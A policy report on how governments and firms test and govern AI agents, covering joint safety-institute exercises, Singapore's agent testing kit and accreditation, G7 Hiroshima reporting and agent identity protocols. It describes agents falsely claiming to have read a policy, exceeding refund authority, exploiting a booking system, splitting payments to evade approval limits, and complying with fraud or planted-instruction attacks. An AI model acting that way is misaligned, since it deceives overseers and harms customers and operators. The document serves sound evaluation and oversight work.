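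The detailed results of the third exercise show that Model E's performance declined at higher temperatures, but the summary's list of key findings attributes the decline to Model F. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the British institute's account of the work, repeats the error. A foreign laboratory that chose its settings from either summary would be cautious with the wrong model.

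The number of attempts changes both the result and its meaning. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts but not on others, and Model E did the same on 39. If an agent solves a task half the time, a laboratory that allows one attempt will report a 50 percent chance of success, while one that allows ten and counts any success will report 99.9 percent. The higher figure is relevant to a criminal who can keep trying, and the lower one to a customer whose complaint a refund agent handles only once. Five attempts were enough to show most of the variation in average scores, and another five reduced the uncertainty very little.

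Token limits had little effect when they were generous. Model E used up its tokens in about 81 percent of its failed attempts at Cybench, but doubling the limit to 5 million hardly helped, because the agent mostly repeated itself. Model F tended to stop early and reached the limit in only 19 percent of its failures. A low limit would have mattered more, since Model F needed about 125,000 tokens to get past 50 percent on Intercode.

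Translation can make an agent look safer or less safe than it is. The translators wrote people's names in Telugu script in both the tasks and the simulated tools, but the agents sometimes changed them back into Roman letters. The tools then found no matching name and the task failed. Both agents refused in English to pose as a Kenyan phone company and send a customer a fake link for changing a mobile money PIN, but both did so in Telugu.

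Model B's pass rate on the leakage tasks was 8 percentage points higher in Farsi than in English. Canada's team read the transcripts and found that in Farsi the agent was less able to use the tools it needed to do harm, not more cautious. The team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves. Translators also changed some of the content, so speakers of different languages weren't always judging the same test. For example, Singapore's Hindi version replaced the Kenyan payment service M-Pesa with Airtel Money.

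According to UK AISI, the two models used to judge whether an agent passed disagreed with people about 23 and 28 percent of the time on average, and were usually more lenient. In some tasks, an agent began to carry out a harmful request and then stopped to ask a question. People counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, but some judge models passed the agent because it hadn't finished the task.

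The differences were much larger on some types of task than those averages suggest. Japan's institute compared human judgments with those of one judge model on the English leakage tasks. When the user's request was harmless but risky, people passed one of the agents on 28 percent of the tasks, while the judge model passed it on 72 percent. On tasks with a planted instruction, people passed the other agent 84 percent of the time, and the judge model passed it only 28 percent of the time. A regulator relying on the judge model would have reached the opposite conclusion from the human judges about the safety of both agents.

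People also disagreed with each other. Japan's 28 percent means it passed the agent on 7 of 25 tasks, but Australia passed the same agent on only 3. The two teams were almost certainly judging the same runs, because three of their other four English figures for this agent are identical. Australia attributes the low score mainly to technical failures, such as output that stopped midway, so the teams may have treated incomplete runs differently. Seah and colleagues also mention cases on which reasonable people differ, such as whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

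### What a regulator could do with the results

Seah and colleagues write that "test results and model capabilities are not the primary focus" of the exercise, whose purpose was to learn how to test agents. A regulator should read the results with that in mind. It couldn't use them to act against Model A, because the paper doesn't name the model. With only 156 tasks, chance could also have affected the results considerably. If the tasks were a random sample of those an agent might be given, the margin of error for Model A's best result of 57 percent would be about 8 percentage points.

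The agents also had few of the protections that a company would add before selling them. A commercial version of Singapore's refund agent might have software that blocks large payments and a filter for harmful requests. Canada's team found that a small filter model recognised 99 percent of the fraud prompts in Telugu as harmful, though the agents complied with many of them. A laboratory that tested an agent with such a filter would probably find it much safer. But a retailer would soon switch off a filter that also blocked honest customers.

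The results are more useful for deciding what to ask a company. If the refund agent will serve Farsi speakers in Toronto, a Canadian regulator could ask for tests in Farsi and ask whether apparent refusals were technical failures. If a company reports a 95 percent pass rate from an automated judge, the regulator could ask how many transcripts people checked. The regulator could do all of this without an agreement with Singapore.

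In the pilot, three institutes reconciled their maths scores. This supports the argument that governments must settle the methods before they can share results, and that it is therefore unfair to fault the exercise for not producing a usable verdict. But the institutes met every week and shared their code to do this, even though each question had only one correct answer. Results from agent tests are likely to be harder to reconcile, because most agent tasks have several acceptable outcomes and many more settings can differ.

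### The Korea and Singapore test

Korea and Singapore then tried to make agent tests more realistic and easier to judge. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes a joint test of whether agents can do ordinary office and customer service work without revealing sensitive data when nobody is trying to trick them. One agent handled refund requests using a simulated customer database and file system, much as the Singapore company's product would. Others set up accounts for new employees, arranged meetings or analysed sales data.

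The institutes modelled their simulated tools on real ones that use the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to software. They also replaced obviously fake details, such as "bob@example.com", because agents in the third exercise had sometimes noticed that they were in a simulation. In some tasks another language model played the customer, who might be angry or change the subject. This made the conversations more lifelike, but the simulated customer sometimes invented facts and misled the agent.

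The institutes gave each task 5 to 15 specific conditions to reduce disagreements over judging. For example, a judge model checked whether the agent had disclosed an API key (a password that programs use) in any email, rather than whether it had disclosed anything "sensitive". Some conditions measured correctness and others safety. If an agent never sent the email, the judge marked the related safety condition as not applicable, so an agent couldn't look safe just by doing nothing.

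Each institute ran 11 scenarios ten times with each of three models, for a total of 660 runs across the institutes. The models were again anonymous, and their labels do not correspond to those in the third exercise.

| Model | Runs meeting every safety condition: Singapore / Korea | Runs meeting every safety and correctness condition: Singapore / Korea | Share of safety conditions met: Singapore / Korea |
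|---|---|---|---|
| A (larger, closed weights) | 56.9% / 34.5% | 39.4% / 8.2% | 84.1% / 79.4% |
| B (larger, open weights) | 35.5% / 13.5% | 13.6% / 2.9% | 69.5% / 59.5% |
| C (smaller, open weights) | 14.4% / 2.9% | 2.1% / 0% | 63.5% / 59.6% |

Both institutes ranked the three models in the same order, so a buyer choosing among them could have used either report. However, a regulator applying a pass mark could reach a different decision depending on which report it used. For example, if both countries required agents to be fully safe in at least half of their runs, Model A would pass in Singapore and fail in Korea.

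Singapore AISI attributes the gap to differences in set-up and in the software around the models. The institutes had agreed on the core tasks and main settings but allowed differences in servers, prompts and how the simulated user took its turns. The judging seems to have contributed less to the gap. Each institute had people check a tenth of its runs. These reviewers disagreed with the judge model on 18 percent of the safety scores at both institutes, and on 6 percent of the correctness scores in Singapore and 7 percent in Korea.

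Scoring agents by their share of perfect runs also magnified the differences. Model A met 85 percent of the correctness conditions in Singapore and 73 percent in Korea. If a task had five conditions and the agent met each independently at these rates, it would meet all five in about 44 percent of runs in Singapore but only 21 percent in Korea. Governments that want to compare results should therefore publish the share of conditions met as well as the share of perfect runs.

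The share of conditions met can also mislead. Model C's safety score of 59.6 percent in Korea looks close to its 63.5 percent in Singapore, but 82 percent of the safety conditions in Korea never applied because the agent had failed at an earlier step. Korea also excluded 41 of the model's 110 runs because they exceeded the turn limit, compared with 13 in Singapore. The Korean score comes from only 47 conditions, so it's hard to conclude anything about how the model would treat sensitive data if it were more competent.

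Some failures in the transcripts should worry any retailer. One agent could not open the company's data-sharing policy, claimed to have read it, and then made up a policy and followed that. Another was supposed to tell customers when their deliveries would arrive, but offered them cancellations and refunds it had no authority to give. These findings should be useful in any country, because regulators can read the transcripts and see what went wrong without having to trust the percentage.

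### The American role

Neither the network nor the US government seems to have explained why the US stayed out of the third exercise after helping to lead the pilot. The change of administration in January 2025 may be part of the reason. The second exercise, held shortly afterward, also lists no American participants. That June, the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the commerce secretary told it to focus on security guidelines and voluntary standards. The new focus could have shifted staff to other work, though the reason may have been more mundane.

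The US remained in the network. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) reports that CAISI, which is part of NIST, hosted the members in San Diego in December 2025, and it presents US participation as a way to promote innovation and American interests. CAISI also influenced the third exercise indirectly, because the cybersecurity strand used CAISI's software to run Cybench.

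American test results became harder to rely on in 2026. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out a new executive order. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) published a letter to two White House officials about the reported pause. In August, Representative Ro Khanna (2026) asked the Commerce Department why the White House had reportedly removed two of CAISI's leaders and blocked its assessments.

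CAISI still worked with its British counterpart. Khanna cites a preliminary evaluation in which the two institutes found that the safeguards of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Because the evaluation was joint, neither government had to accept a result produced without its own institute.

### Shared guidance and the acceptance of findings

The network published its first best-practice guidance in July 2026, when members met in Seoul. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for outside evaluators who use existing tests, and covers practices such as choosing a benchmark, recording settings and finding faults. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* recommends these practices to make results more reliable and repeatable.

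The guidance does not cover agent evaluations. NAAIMES notes that many of the recommended practices still apply, but that agent evaluations raise further issues, including how to design the software around the model and the isolated environment in which it runs. Differences of this kind separated the Korean and Singaporean scores. For now, the guidance refers evaluators to other documents, including a draft from NIST and an example protocol from METR, an independent evaluator. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members plan to agree on further practices, with particular attention to agents. Singapore has written its own guide for firms that test agents.

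Even if the guidance covered agents, two laboratories could follow it and still report different scores for the refund agent. NAAIMES advises evaluators always to score outputs in the same way, but lets them vary the prompts and settings when they want to find out the most that a model can do. That is sensible for research, because a prompt that suits one model may lead evaluators to underestimate another. A government that wanted to accept foreign reports would need a stricter rule that fixed the prompts, tools and limits and set a pass mark. The guidance provides no pass mark, since it also excludes the interpretation of results.

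Evaluators also face the difficulty of how much they can disclose. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which Canada's institute wrote for the network, argues that they should report enough for others to understand and trust their results. UK AISI describes the Canadian position as maximum transparency, except for details that could help someone misuse a model or spoil future tests. For the refund agent, those details would include the exact complaints that tricked it into paying. Publishing them would help fraudsters, but a foreign regulator that can't see them has little chance of finding a mistake like "encrypt.txt". The institutes could share them confidentially, as they shared code in the pilot, if their governments trusted each other enough.

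No member appears to have accepted another's finding about an agent in place of its own assessment, but the institutes have relied on each other in smaller ways. In the third exercise, six of them judged or checked transcripts of Singapore's runs, and three used American software. This took a fair amount of scientific trust and saved everyone work, but none of them had to approve or ban a product based on the results. In terms of the five degrees of connection, the institutes are partway to a common test method for agents.

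The EU may be the first place where such results affect a regulator's decision, because the AI Office is both a member of the network and an enforcer. NAAIMES points out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires evaluations to be reproducible and to have internal validity (the test is sound) and external validity (its results hold outside the laboratory). A US developer could submit a report from Singapore's institute as part of its evidence, and the AI Office could judge it by those criteria. Accepting that report would not commit the AI Office to accepting the next one from the same institute.

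## Singapore's agent testing kit and accreditation of testing firms

Government institutes have tested agents mainly to learn how to test them, so a retailer that wants evidence about a particular refund agent will usually need a private testing firm. On 14 October 2026, Singapore announced two measures that should help. IMDA released its Starter Kit for Testing Agentic Systems for Safety and Reliability, and the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, named the first five firms it had accredited to test AI applications. Both measures matter for mutual recognition, because a foreign authority can accept a test report only if it trusts the test method and the firm that used it.

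### The kit's four steps, applied to the refund agent

AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) lists four steps for testing an agent: identify the risks, design tests, analyse the results and logs, and keep monitoring and retesting. Testers examine the agent's actions throughout a task as well as its final output. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) reports that they check which tools the agent used, what information it opened, what decisions it made, whether it stayed within its permissions and whether the safeguards worked.

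IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, gave an example of why it matters how an agent completes a task. When someone in Australia asked an agent to book a gym class, it found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waitlist. A tester who checked only whether the user got into the class could have recorded a success.

Suppose the Singapore company lets its agent pay refunds of up to $200 and requires a clerk's approval for anything larger. In the first step, the company lists what could go wrong, including the risk that the agent pays out more than $200 without asking. In the second, the testers write complaints that might lead it to do so. In one, an angry customer with a genuine claim for a $380 coat threatens to post a bad review. The testers run this complaint several times, and the agent uses a simulated payment tool so that no money moves.

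The third step is to read the results and logs. One run might look like this.

| Logged item | What the agent did | How a tester would read it |
|---|---|---|
| Data read | Opened the customer's order and a photo of the coat | It needed both |
| Data read | Opened three other customers' complaints about the same coat | It didn't need these, so it broke its data permissions |
| Decision | Judged the claim genuine | Correct |
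| Tool called | Paid $190, then another $190 | Each payment is under the limit, but together they avoid the clerk |
| Final message | Told the customer that $380 was on its way | True |

The customer got the right amount, so the run would pass a test that checks only the outcome. The log also shows that a safeguard is badly designed, because the payment software blocks any single payment above $200 but doesn't add up the payments on one complaint. The company can fix this without changing the model.

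The testers then have to turn many runs into a result. Suppose the customer gets the correct refund in 291 of 300 runs, but the agent exceeded its permissions in 12 of those 291. The agent scores 97 percent if testers count every correct refund, and 93 percent if they count only those where it stayed within its permissions. Two laboratories could therefore publish different scores for identical runs.

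Someone also has to decide whether 93 percent is good enough. At 10,000 complaints a month, that score would mean about 300 wrong refunds and another 400 correct ones where the agent broke a rule. IMDA's earlier *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, which the new kit builds on, gives guidance on deciding what scores are good enough and how much testing different contexts need. Two companies could follow that guidance and still choose different pass marks.

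The fourth step continues after release. The company could watch for complaints that involve more than one payment and rerun the 300 test complaints whenever the US developer updates the model. A retailer abroad should ask when the company last reran them and on which model version.

IMDA consulted government agencies, Singapore's AI Safety Institute and more than 20 companies that deploy or test AI, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. This might help the method spread, since some of these companies sell agents in many countries. But CNA's *Singapore forms task force to strengthen defences against AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) describes the kit as a first version, and IMDA plans to update it.

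### Few agents in the earlier pilots

The kit draws partly on tests that Singapore has been arranging since 2025. In the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which finished that May, 16 testing firms worked with 17 companies from ten industries to test generative AI applications that the companies were using, according to BioSpectrum Asia. The AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) reports that the pilot's permanent successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors and 12 geographies.

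Only a few of these tests directly concern agents. The foundation's recap lists 13 recent case studies and describes two of the products as agentic or as using autonomous agents. The testing firm Asenion examined one, a hiring product from impress.ai, and Knovel Engineering tested the other, an accounting app from Earlybird AI. The case closest to the refund agent's business is a retail customer service chatbot that Vulcan tested, but it only answers questions from a list of company-approved FAQs. A retailer could learn very little from a good result for that chatbot about whether an agent with access to a payment system would stay within a $200 limit.

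The shortage of agents may reflect what companies were willing to deploy. At an earlier event, described in the foundation's *Testing Agentic AI systems in the real world*, Anup Kumar of IBM said most of IBM's clients in the region were enthusiastic about multi-step workflows and tool calls but were limiting autonomy for now. The refund agent that only drafts payments for a clerk would fit this pattern.

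According to the AI Verify Foundation, IMDA or another regulator receives the sandbox's results only if the company or the tester explicitly requests it and the regulator agrees. This gives companies less reason to hide their agents' weaknesses from testers, but it also gives regulators, in Singapore or elsewhere, little practice in relying on such results.

### What the accreditation covers

Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme in May 2026. According to EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026), the foundation wanted the programme because nobody had clearly defined what a qualified AI testing firm was, which made capable firms hard to identify. The first five accredited firms were AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan.

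The AI Verify Foundation accredits testing firms itself, and its *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* sets out the criteria. A firm must show that it can provide the testing services it claims to offer, which the foundation checks against guidelines such as IMDA's kit for applications built on language models. The firm also needs a relevant track record, sustainable finances and the capacity to do the work. Applying is free, and firms must renew their accreditation after 12 months.

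An accredited firm is not necessarily accredited to test agents. Ng said that the foundation recognises firms for specific competencies, so a retailer has to ask what each firm's accreditation covers. The programme is for firms that test generative AI applications. That doesn't exclude agents, but the kit that the foundation gives as an example of its guidelines left agentic AI to future work. The AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library* lists the five risks in that kit: inaccuracy, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leakage and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. A firm could test well for all five without ever having checked whether an agent splits a payment to avoid a limit.

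IMDA announced the agent kit on the same day as the first five firms, so the foundation probably hadn't judged the firms against the finished version, though some may have seen drafts. At renewal, the foundation takes account of any updates to the programme's scope or standards, so it could examine the same firms on agents within a year.

The foundation also warns buyers that an assessment doesn't cover later changes to a system, differences in deployment or "integration risks with third-party systems". These omissions might be minor for a chatbot that answers legal questions, but the refund agent works through the retailer's payment software and customer database, so much of its risk lies in integration. The Singapore company would be wise to ask its tester to cover those connections as well.

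Foreign firms can apparently apply if they do business in Singapore. The published criteria include "a commitment of business activity in Singapore" but nothing about nationality. Resaro has joint headquarters in Singapore and Europe, according to IMDA, and PwC Singapore belongs to a global network. A laboratory in Munich with no plans to work in Singapore would probably not qualify, however good its tests are. This condition suits a programme meant to build up a supply of local testers, but not mutual recognition. By contrast, the telecoms arrangement allows an American laboratory to test routers for the Singaporean market in the United States.

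### Whether foreign authorities accept the reports

No foreign authority appears to have agreed to accept reports from the accredited firms. Neither the foundation's description of the programme nor the accounts of the October announcement mention one. The programme is very new, and few regulators have a rule on agents that a test report could satisfy. As with ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, the accreditation is probably most useful to private buyers for now.

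A foreign authority would also have questions about the accreditation, such as how the foundation treats a firm that helped design the refund agent and then tested it. The foundation's criteria have no heading for impartiality. Fion Lee-Madan of Asenion said in May that accreditation lets testing firms prove their independence, and the foundation may well look at independence when it considers a firm's standing.

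The programme is also separate from the international accreditation arrangement to which the Singapore Accreditation Council belongs. For testing laboratories, that arrangement relies on the international competence standard ISO/IEC 17025, which the foundation's criteria don't mention. If the council accredited a firm to ISO/IEC 17025 with agent testing in its scope, foreign authorities would have a familiar reason to trust it. The council would first need a method precise enough to judge the firm against, and the starter kit may not provide one because it leaves companies to design their own tests.

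Singapore is also promoting an international testing standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, which could eventually supply part of that method. According to TechNode Global, the standard should make test results more reproducible and easier to compare. EnterpriseSG's release *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* links the project to IMDA's earlier kit and the sandbox. Another government would find it easier to adopt an ISO standard than a Singaporean guide. But the standard builds on work that mostly concerned applications such as chatbots, so it may need substantial additions before two laboratories could use it to test a refund agent in the same way.

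### Outside assurance in the UK and Illinois

The British government has focused more on the people who do the assessing. It published a roadmap for third-party AI assurance on 3 September 2025. According to UKAS, the roadmap commits to professionalising the field, strengthening skills frameworks, improving information sharing and setting up an innovation fund. A government consortium is now working on the subject, and UKAS says in BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* that it wants to help shape approaches to "standards, competencies and international interoperability".

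The roadmap also considered certifying assurance processes and accrediting organisations. *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*, from ICAEW, the English and Welsh accountants' institute, explains that certifying processes would quickly make assessments more consistent, and that basing assessments on global technical standards might open foreign markets. But certification can be expensive for small firms, as the government had seen in cybersecurity, and the standards could become outdated because AI changes quickly. Accrediting organisations is closer to Singapore's approach.

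Training people has an advantage in a young field because a good tester can adapt when agents change, while a fixed procedure may not. Another country might also find a professional qualification easier to recognise than a local accreditation that requires local business activity. But a regulator who receives a test report also needs to know how much time and access the tester had, because a well-qualified tester with two days and no access to the logs could easily miss the split payment.

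An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require large developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI models, to have annual independent audits from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law with such a requirement. The requirement guarantees some demand for auditors, which Singapore's voluntary programme can't do. The Singapore company wouldn't need an audit for its refund agent, because it doesn't develop a frontier model, but the American developer that supplies its model might.

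Because of these differences, an assessor who qualifies in one place is unlikely to qualify automatically in another. Resaro's accreditation is evidence that it can run certain tests on applications, such as a retailer's customer service tool. It would be at most partial evidence that Resaro could audit a frontier developer, because that audit examines the developer rather than an application. An auditor who had spent a year examining a developer for Illinois would still have to show the foundation that it can carry out specific technical tests, and would need some business in Singapore.

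A British professional qualification could support a firm's application in Singapore by showing that its staff are competent. But the foundation accredits firms, so the tester's employer would have to apply and also show that it has the finances and capacity. A Singaporean firm's accreditation might not be enough in Britain if buyers there came to expect individual testers to hold qualifications.

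Large testing firms will probably qualify separately in each country where they work, much as BSI obtained three accreditations for ISO/IEC 42001. Doing so is harder for a five-person laboratory, even if it knows more than anyone else about how agents bypass payment limits.

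## Company reports on agents under the G7 Hiroshima process

The Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began in 2023, asks companies to describe publicly how they manage AI risks by answering a common questionnaire. The Singapore company could fill it in once and send the link to retailers and regulators in every country where it sells the refund agent. However, they would all be relying on the company's own account of its practices.

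### From a code of conduct to a questionnaire

During Japan's presidency in 2023, the G7 issued a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI systems. The code lists 11 voluntary actions in areas such as risk assessment, incident reporting and information sharing. The following year, under Italy's presidency, the G7 urged the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) to find a way to monitor whether companies follow the code. The resulting reporting framework opened in February 2025 (OECD, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*), and companies published 25 reports that year. The OECD's first analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025), covered 20 organisations.

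The OECD launched version 2.0 of the reporting framework on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries (OECD (2026)). The new version is simpler for small companies, covers agents and distinguishes three roles. For the refund agent, the US firm is the model developer, the Singapore company is the application developer and the retailer is the deployer. All three could file reports without mentioning the refund agent, because each report covers an organisation rather than a product.

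### What version 2.0 asks about agents

The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* is a questionnaire with 31 numbered questions, several of which deal with agents. Many of the questions combine checkboxes with space for a description.

| Subject of the question | What a company can tick | What the Singapore company might have in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks before and after release | Specific practices for agents; assessment of risks from several agents interacting | Running 300 invented complaints; testing the agent alongside a retailer's fraud-detection agent |
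| Responding to problems after release | Monitoring and emergency controls for agents, such as interrupting a series of actions or revoking delegated authority | A switch that disables the payment tool |
| Controls on agents | Limits on what the agent can do; human oversight or interruption; monitoring; logging | A $200 limit in the payment software; a clerk's approval above it; alerts for repeated payments; a record of every payment |
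| Telling users about AI | Disclosure when a system acts autonomously or on a user's behalf | A notice that an agent decides on refunds |

Other questions are more open-ended. One is about how the company decides that a severe risk is unreasonable, and the answer can include any special treatment of agents. Another is about the company's risk management overall, and the answer should distinguish agents from other AI systems "where relevant". The company can also report whether a national AI safety institute took part in its testing, and whether it uses ISO/IEC 42001 or the NIST AI RMF.

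A company with no controls can tick "Not currently implemented" in the question on controls, but the four main boxes are very broad. The Singapore company's competitor, which tolerates many more wrongful refunds, could tick all four, and so could a company that lets its agent pay $5,000 without approval. Companies can use the comments to report how much an agent can pay without approval, how often clerks reject a payment and how many wrongful refunds get through, but they don't have to.

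### What the 31 organisations reported

*Inside AI risk management* (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026) analysed 31 reports that organisations submitted between June and September 2026. *Governing agentic AI* (Russo and Choi, 2026) then examined the same reports for information about agents and found that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy them, from a few internal research agents to agentic features in thousands of product releases.

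Of these 26 organisations, 20 (77 percent) report specific practices for identifying risks from agents, and 16 (62 percent) describe how they handle agents in risk management over a system's life cycle. Only 8 (31 percent) describe assessing the whole system, meaning the model and its tools, data, memory, connections, workflows and surroundings.

The last figure matters most for a company like the one in Singapore, because assessing the model alone could easily miss the gap in the payment software that let the company's agent split a refund to avoid the clerk. Assessing the whole system doesn't seem to require a large staff. Russo and Choi quote a company with fewer than ten employees that checks which connectors and tools each AI product can reach, and "what it could do without human action".

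The other 18 organisations may assess whole systems, and not only the model, without having reported it. The questionnaire could also explain some of the difference between the figures, because it has a tick-box for agent-specific ways of identifying risks but none for assessing the whole system. A company is counted as assessing the whole system only if it described doing so.

OECD's *Agentic AI in organisations* (2026), published in September, provides separate evidence on how much autonomy organisations give their agents. It draws on interviews with 25 organisations that develop or use agents. PyTorchKR, a Korean developer forum, summarises the study in *OECD, 25개 조직 인터뷰로 본 에이전틱 AI 도입 현황* (2026). None of the organisations said it had deployed agents with unlimited autonomy. They generally restricted an agent to a defined range of tasks and required a person's approval for actions that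 are hard to reverse, such as making payments or deleting data. An agent that pays refunds of up to $200 without approval would therefore have somewhat more freedom than was usual in this group.

The interviewers contacted 74 organisations, and 25 took part, nine of them Japanese. Organisations that regretted giving an agent broad autonomy were perhaps less likely to agree to an interview. Participants reported problems that their controls hadn't solved, including a shortage of tools for evaluating agents, attacks through planted instructions, and uncertainty about which organisation is responsible when something goes wrong.

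### How comparable the answers are

Salesforce sells customer service agents under the name Agentforce. Its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the first version of the questionnaire, which asked in general terms how a company identifies risks. The report describes security tests in which Salesforce staff try to manipulate an agent's goals, poison the information it relies on, exploit its memory and turn several agents against each other.

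The very small company that Russo and Choi quote also explains how it identifies risks, though under version 2.0. It maps what an agent can reach, while Salesforce tests the agent by attacking it. A careful company would do both, and Salesforce's tests do include authorisation and how the agent interacts with other systems. But the retailer can't tell from these answers which company's agent is less likely to pay a fraudster, or even which company looked harder for risks.

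Figures in company reports don't necessarily help buyers assess agents. Salesforce reports that testing before launch reduced toxic, biased or unsafe outputs by 35 percent in a marketing feature, and that work with a partner reduced biased outputs from 69 to 4 percent. The second result is more informative because it gives the starting point. But both results concern the text a system produces, and a retailer buying a refund agent is at least as worried about the actions it takes.

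Salesforce's answer on human oversight raises a similar problem. The company uses "mindful friction", its term for deliberate pauses in a workflow so that a person can review critical actions. A retailer would want to know whether a $150 refund counts as critical. Under version 2.0, Salesforce could tick the box for human oversight, which would make it easier to count alongside other companies, but the retailer still wouldn't know whether a person would review the refund.

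The 2025 reports also differed greatly in length. Brookings' *HAIP Report Annex* (2026) lists them with what appear to be page counts: 10 for Anthropic, 34 for Salesforce and 60 for Microsoft. A longer report may reflect better practices, more products or just wordier answers. The tick-boxes in version 2.0 and official advice on how to answer should reduce this problem. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications has published a guide that explains the purpose of the questions and what an answer should contain.

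### Who reads the reports and who checks them

The OECD publishes every report in full on its website. It also analyses the reports as a group, and its next study will use those submitted by 15 January 2027.

Under the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff verify that an organisation is based in an eligible jurisdiction, that it has answered every question and that its links work. They do not check whether the answers are true. The organisation attests that the information is accurate to the best of its knowledge. If the Singapore company ticks the box for logging, and its agent records every payment but no employee has opened the logs since March, the answer is true and passes every check even though the split payments continue.

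Under the rules, the OECD can ask for supporting information that it won't publish, and it can remove a company from its list of participants for giving inaccurate information or acting inconsistently with its report. Publishing the reports also helps, because a former employee or a rival might notice a false statement that would have gone unchallenged in a private file. But the OECD doesn't look for such cases, so somebody else would probably have to find the problem first.

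The reports are also published, so the OECD tells organisations to leave out anything confidential or sensitive. For the refund agent, this would include the complaints that tricked it into paying and any weaknesses the company hasn't fixed. A regulator would find these details more useful than a general description of the testing programme.

The 31 reporting organisations chose to take part, so they are not a representative sample of companies with agents. Nine are from France, seven from Japan, six from the United States and four from Canada, while none is from Singapore, the UK or China. They include OpenAI and Microsoft, but also the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in Korea. That 26 of them build or deploy agents is therefore weak evidence of how common agents are elsewhere, and the 20 that look for agent-specific risks may well be more careful than companies that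 did not take part.

Some companies that pledged to report have not yet done so. At the launch in May, the OECD named more than 50 organisations that had pledged to complete the new questionnaire. By late November, about 20 of them appeared in its list of published reports. Amazon, Mistral AI and Capgemini were among those not listed, although Amazon had published a report under the first version of the questionnaire. Some may be waiting for the January deadline. Some companies that were not on the list of pledges, such as Anthropic, also reported.

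### Can one report replace several?

*HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* (Goldman, 2026), by Salesforce's chief ethical and humane use officer, argues that fragmented regulation is a major obstacle to responsible AI. According to the paper, companies spend their time reconciling definitions if every country defines risk and transparency differently, and a common framework gives them shared terms for explaining what they do. The OECD also says version 2.0 of the reporting framework supports interoperability, because it draws on the Hiroshima code and other widely used approaches to managing risk.

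Kerry, Kornbluh and colleagues (2026), writing for Brookings, regard the framework as a significant advance in international AI governance. According to the *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, participants found the process useful internally. This is plausible even if no outsider reads the reports, because an employee who has to explain how the company would interrupt its agent may find that nobody there knows how. A stricter scheme might also attract fewer participants, especially among small companies that could not afford an audit.

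The argument about duplication depends on whether governments accept a Hiroshima report in place of the filings they require, and none appears to. The OECD's terms state that participation "does not constitute compliance with, or equivalence to, other frameworks", and being listed doesn't certify that a company follows the Hiroshima code. A government could still decide to accept the reports under its own rules, but the OECD's launch announcement and terms of participation name none that does.

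For now, the company mostly saves drafting time. If regulators in three countries each ask how it supervises the refund agent, it can write one answer for the OECD and paste it into all three forms. It still has to file the forms, check that the answer fits each country's definitions and keep all three up to date. Private buyers are more flexible. A retailer in Osaka that sends every supplier 40 questions could accept a link to the report as the answer to half of them.

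Governments could make the saving larger without trusting unverified claims about safety. A regulator that wants to know who is responsible for AI risk at a company, or how the company trains its staff, would have to rely on the company's description anyway. It could accept the company's Hiroshima answers to those questions and require the company to confirm them under local law. It would still need to ask separately for test results and legally required incident reports, because an annual public document would not alert it promptly if an agent started sending payments to the wrong people.

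The questionnaire could help show whether this is worth doing. It includes an optional request for the staff time and annual expense a company devotes to compliance. If enough companies answered, and separated the cost of the Hiroshima report from that of national filings, governments could better estimate how much duplication they could remove.

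## Protocols that identify an agent across organisations and borders

A retailer can take weeks to read a supplier's certificates and test reports, but it has about a second to check an unfamiliar agent that tries to buy something from its website. Suppose a shopper in Singapore uses a shopping agent, run by a US company, to order a coat from a retailer in Lyon. The retailer's software has to check whether the agent belongs to that company, whether the shopper sent it and whether it may spend €240. Identity protocols let the software do all of this automatically, but they don't help the retailer judge whether the agent is safe.

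### Four questions about the shopping agent

The retailer wants to know which agent is placing the order, who answers for it, what it may do and whether it is safe. The agent shows which agent it is by proving that it holds a particular cryptographic key, which is called authentication. A record linking that key to a company or person shows who answers for the agent. Authorisation covers what the agent may do, and delegation is how the shopper passes limited authority to it. A protocol can carry all of this information because somebody can sign a record of it. A signature can't establish whether the agent is safe, because that depends on how the agent behaves.

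For example, a dishonest seller on the retailer's site might hide an instruction in a product page telling agents to add a €90 umbrella. If the coat costs €150, the agent can buy both without exceeding the €250 limit. Its identity is genuine and a known company runs it, but the shopper never wanted an umbrella. Some agents followed planted instructions of this kind in the government institutes' joint tests.

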